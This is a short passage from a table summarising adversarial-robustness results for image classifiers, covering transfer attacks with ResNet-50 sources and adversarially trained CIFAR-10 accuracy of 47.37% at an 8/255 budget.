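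| Making attacks that transfer | ℓ2 0.01 to 5 | ℓ2 0.1 to 1 against standard networks | Strong for ResNet-50 sources, weak for others |
| Resisting deliberate attackers | ℓ∞ 1/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | 47.37% under attack at 8/255, after training at 8/255 | Strong that small budgets are not enough |
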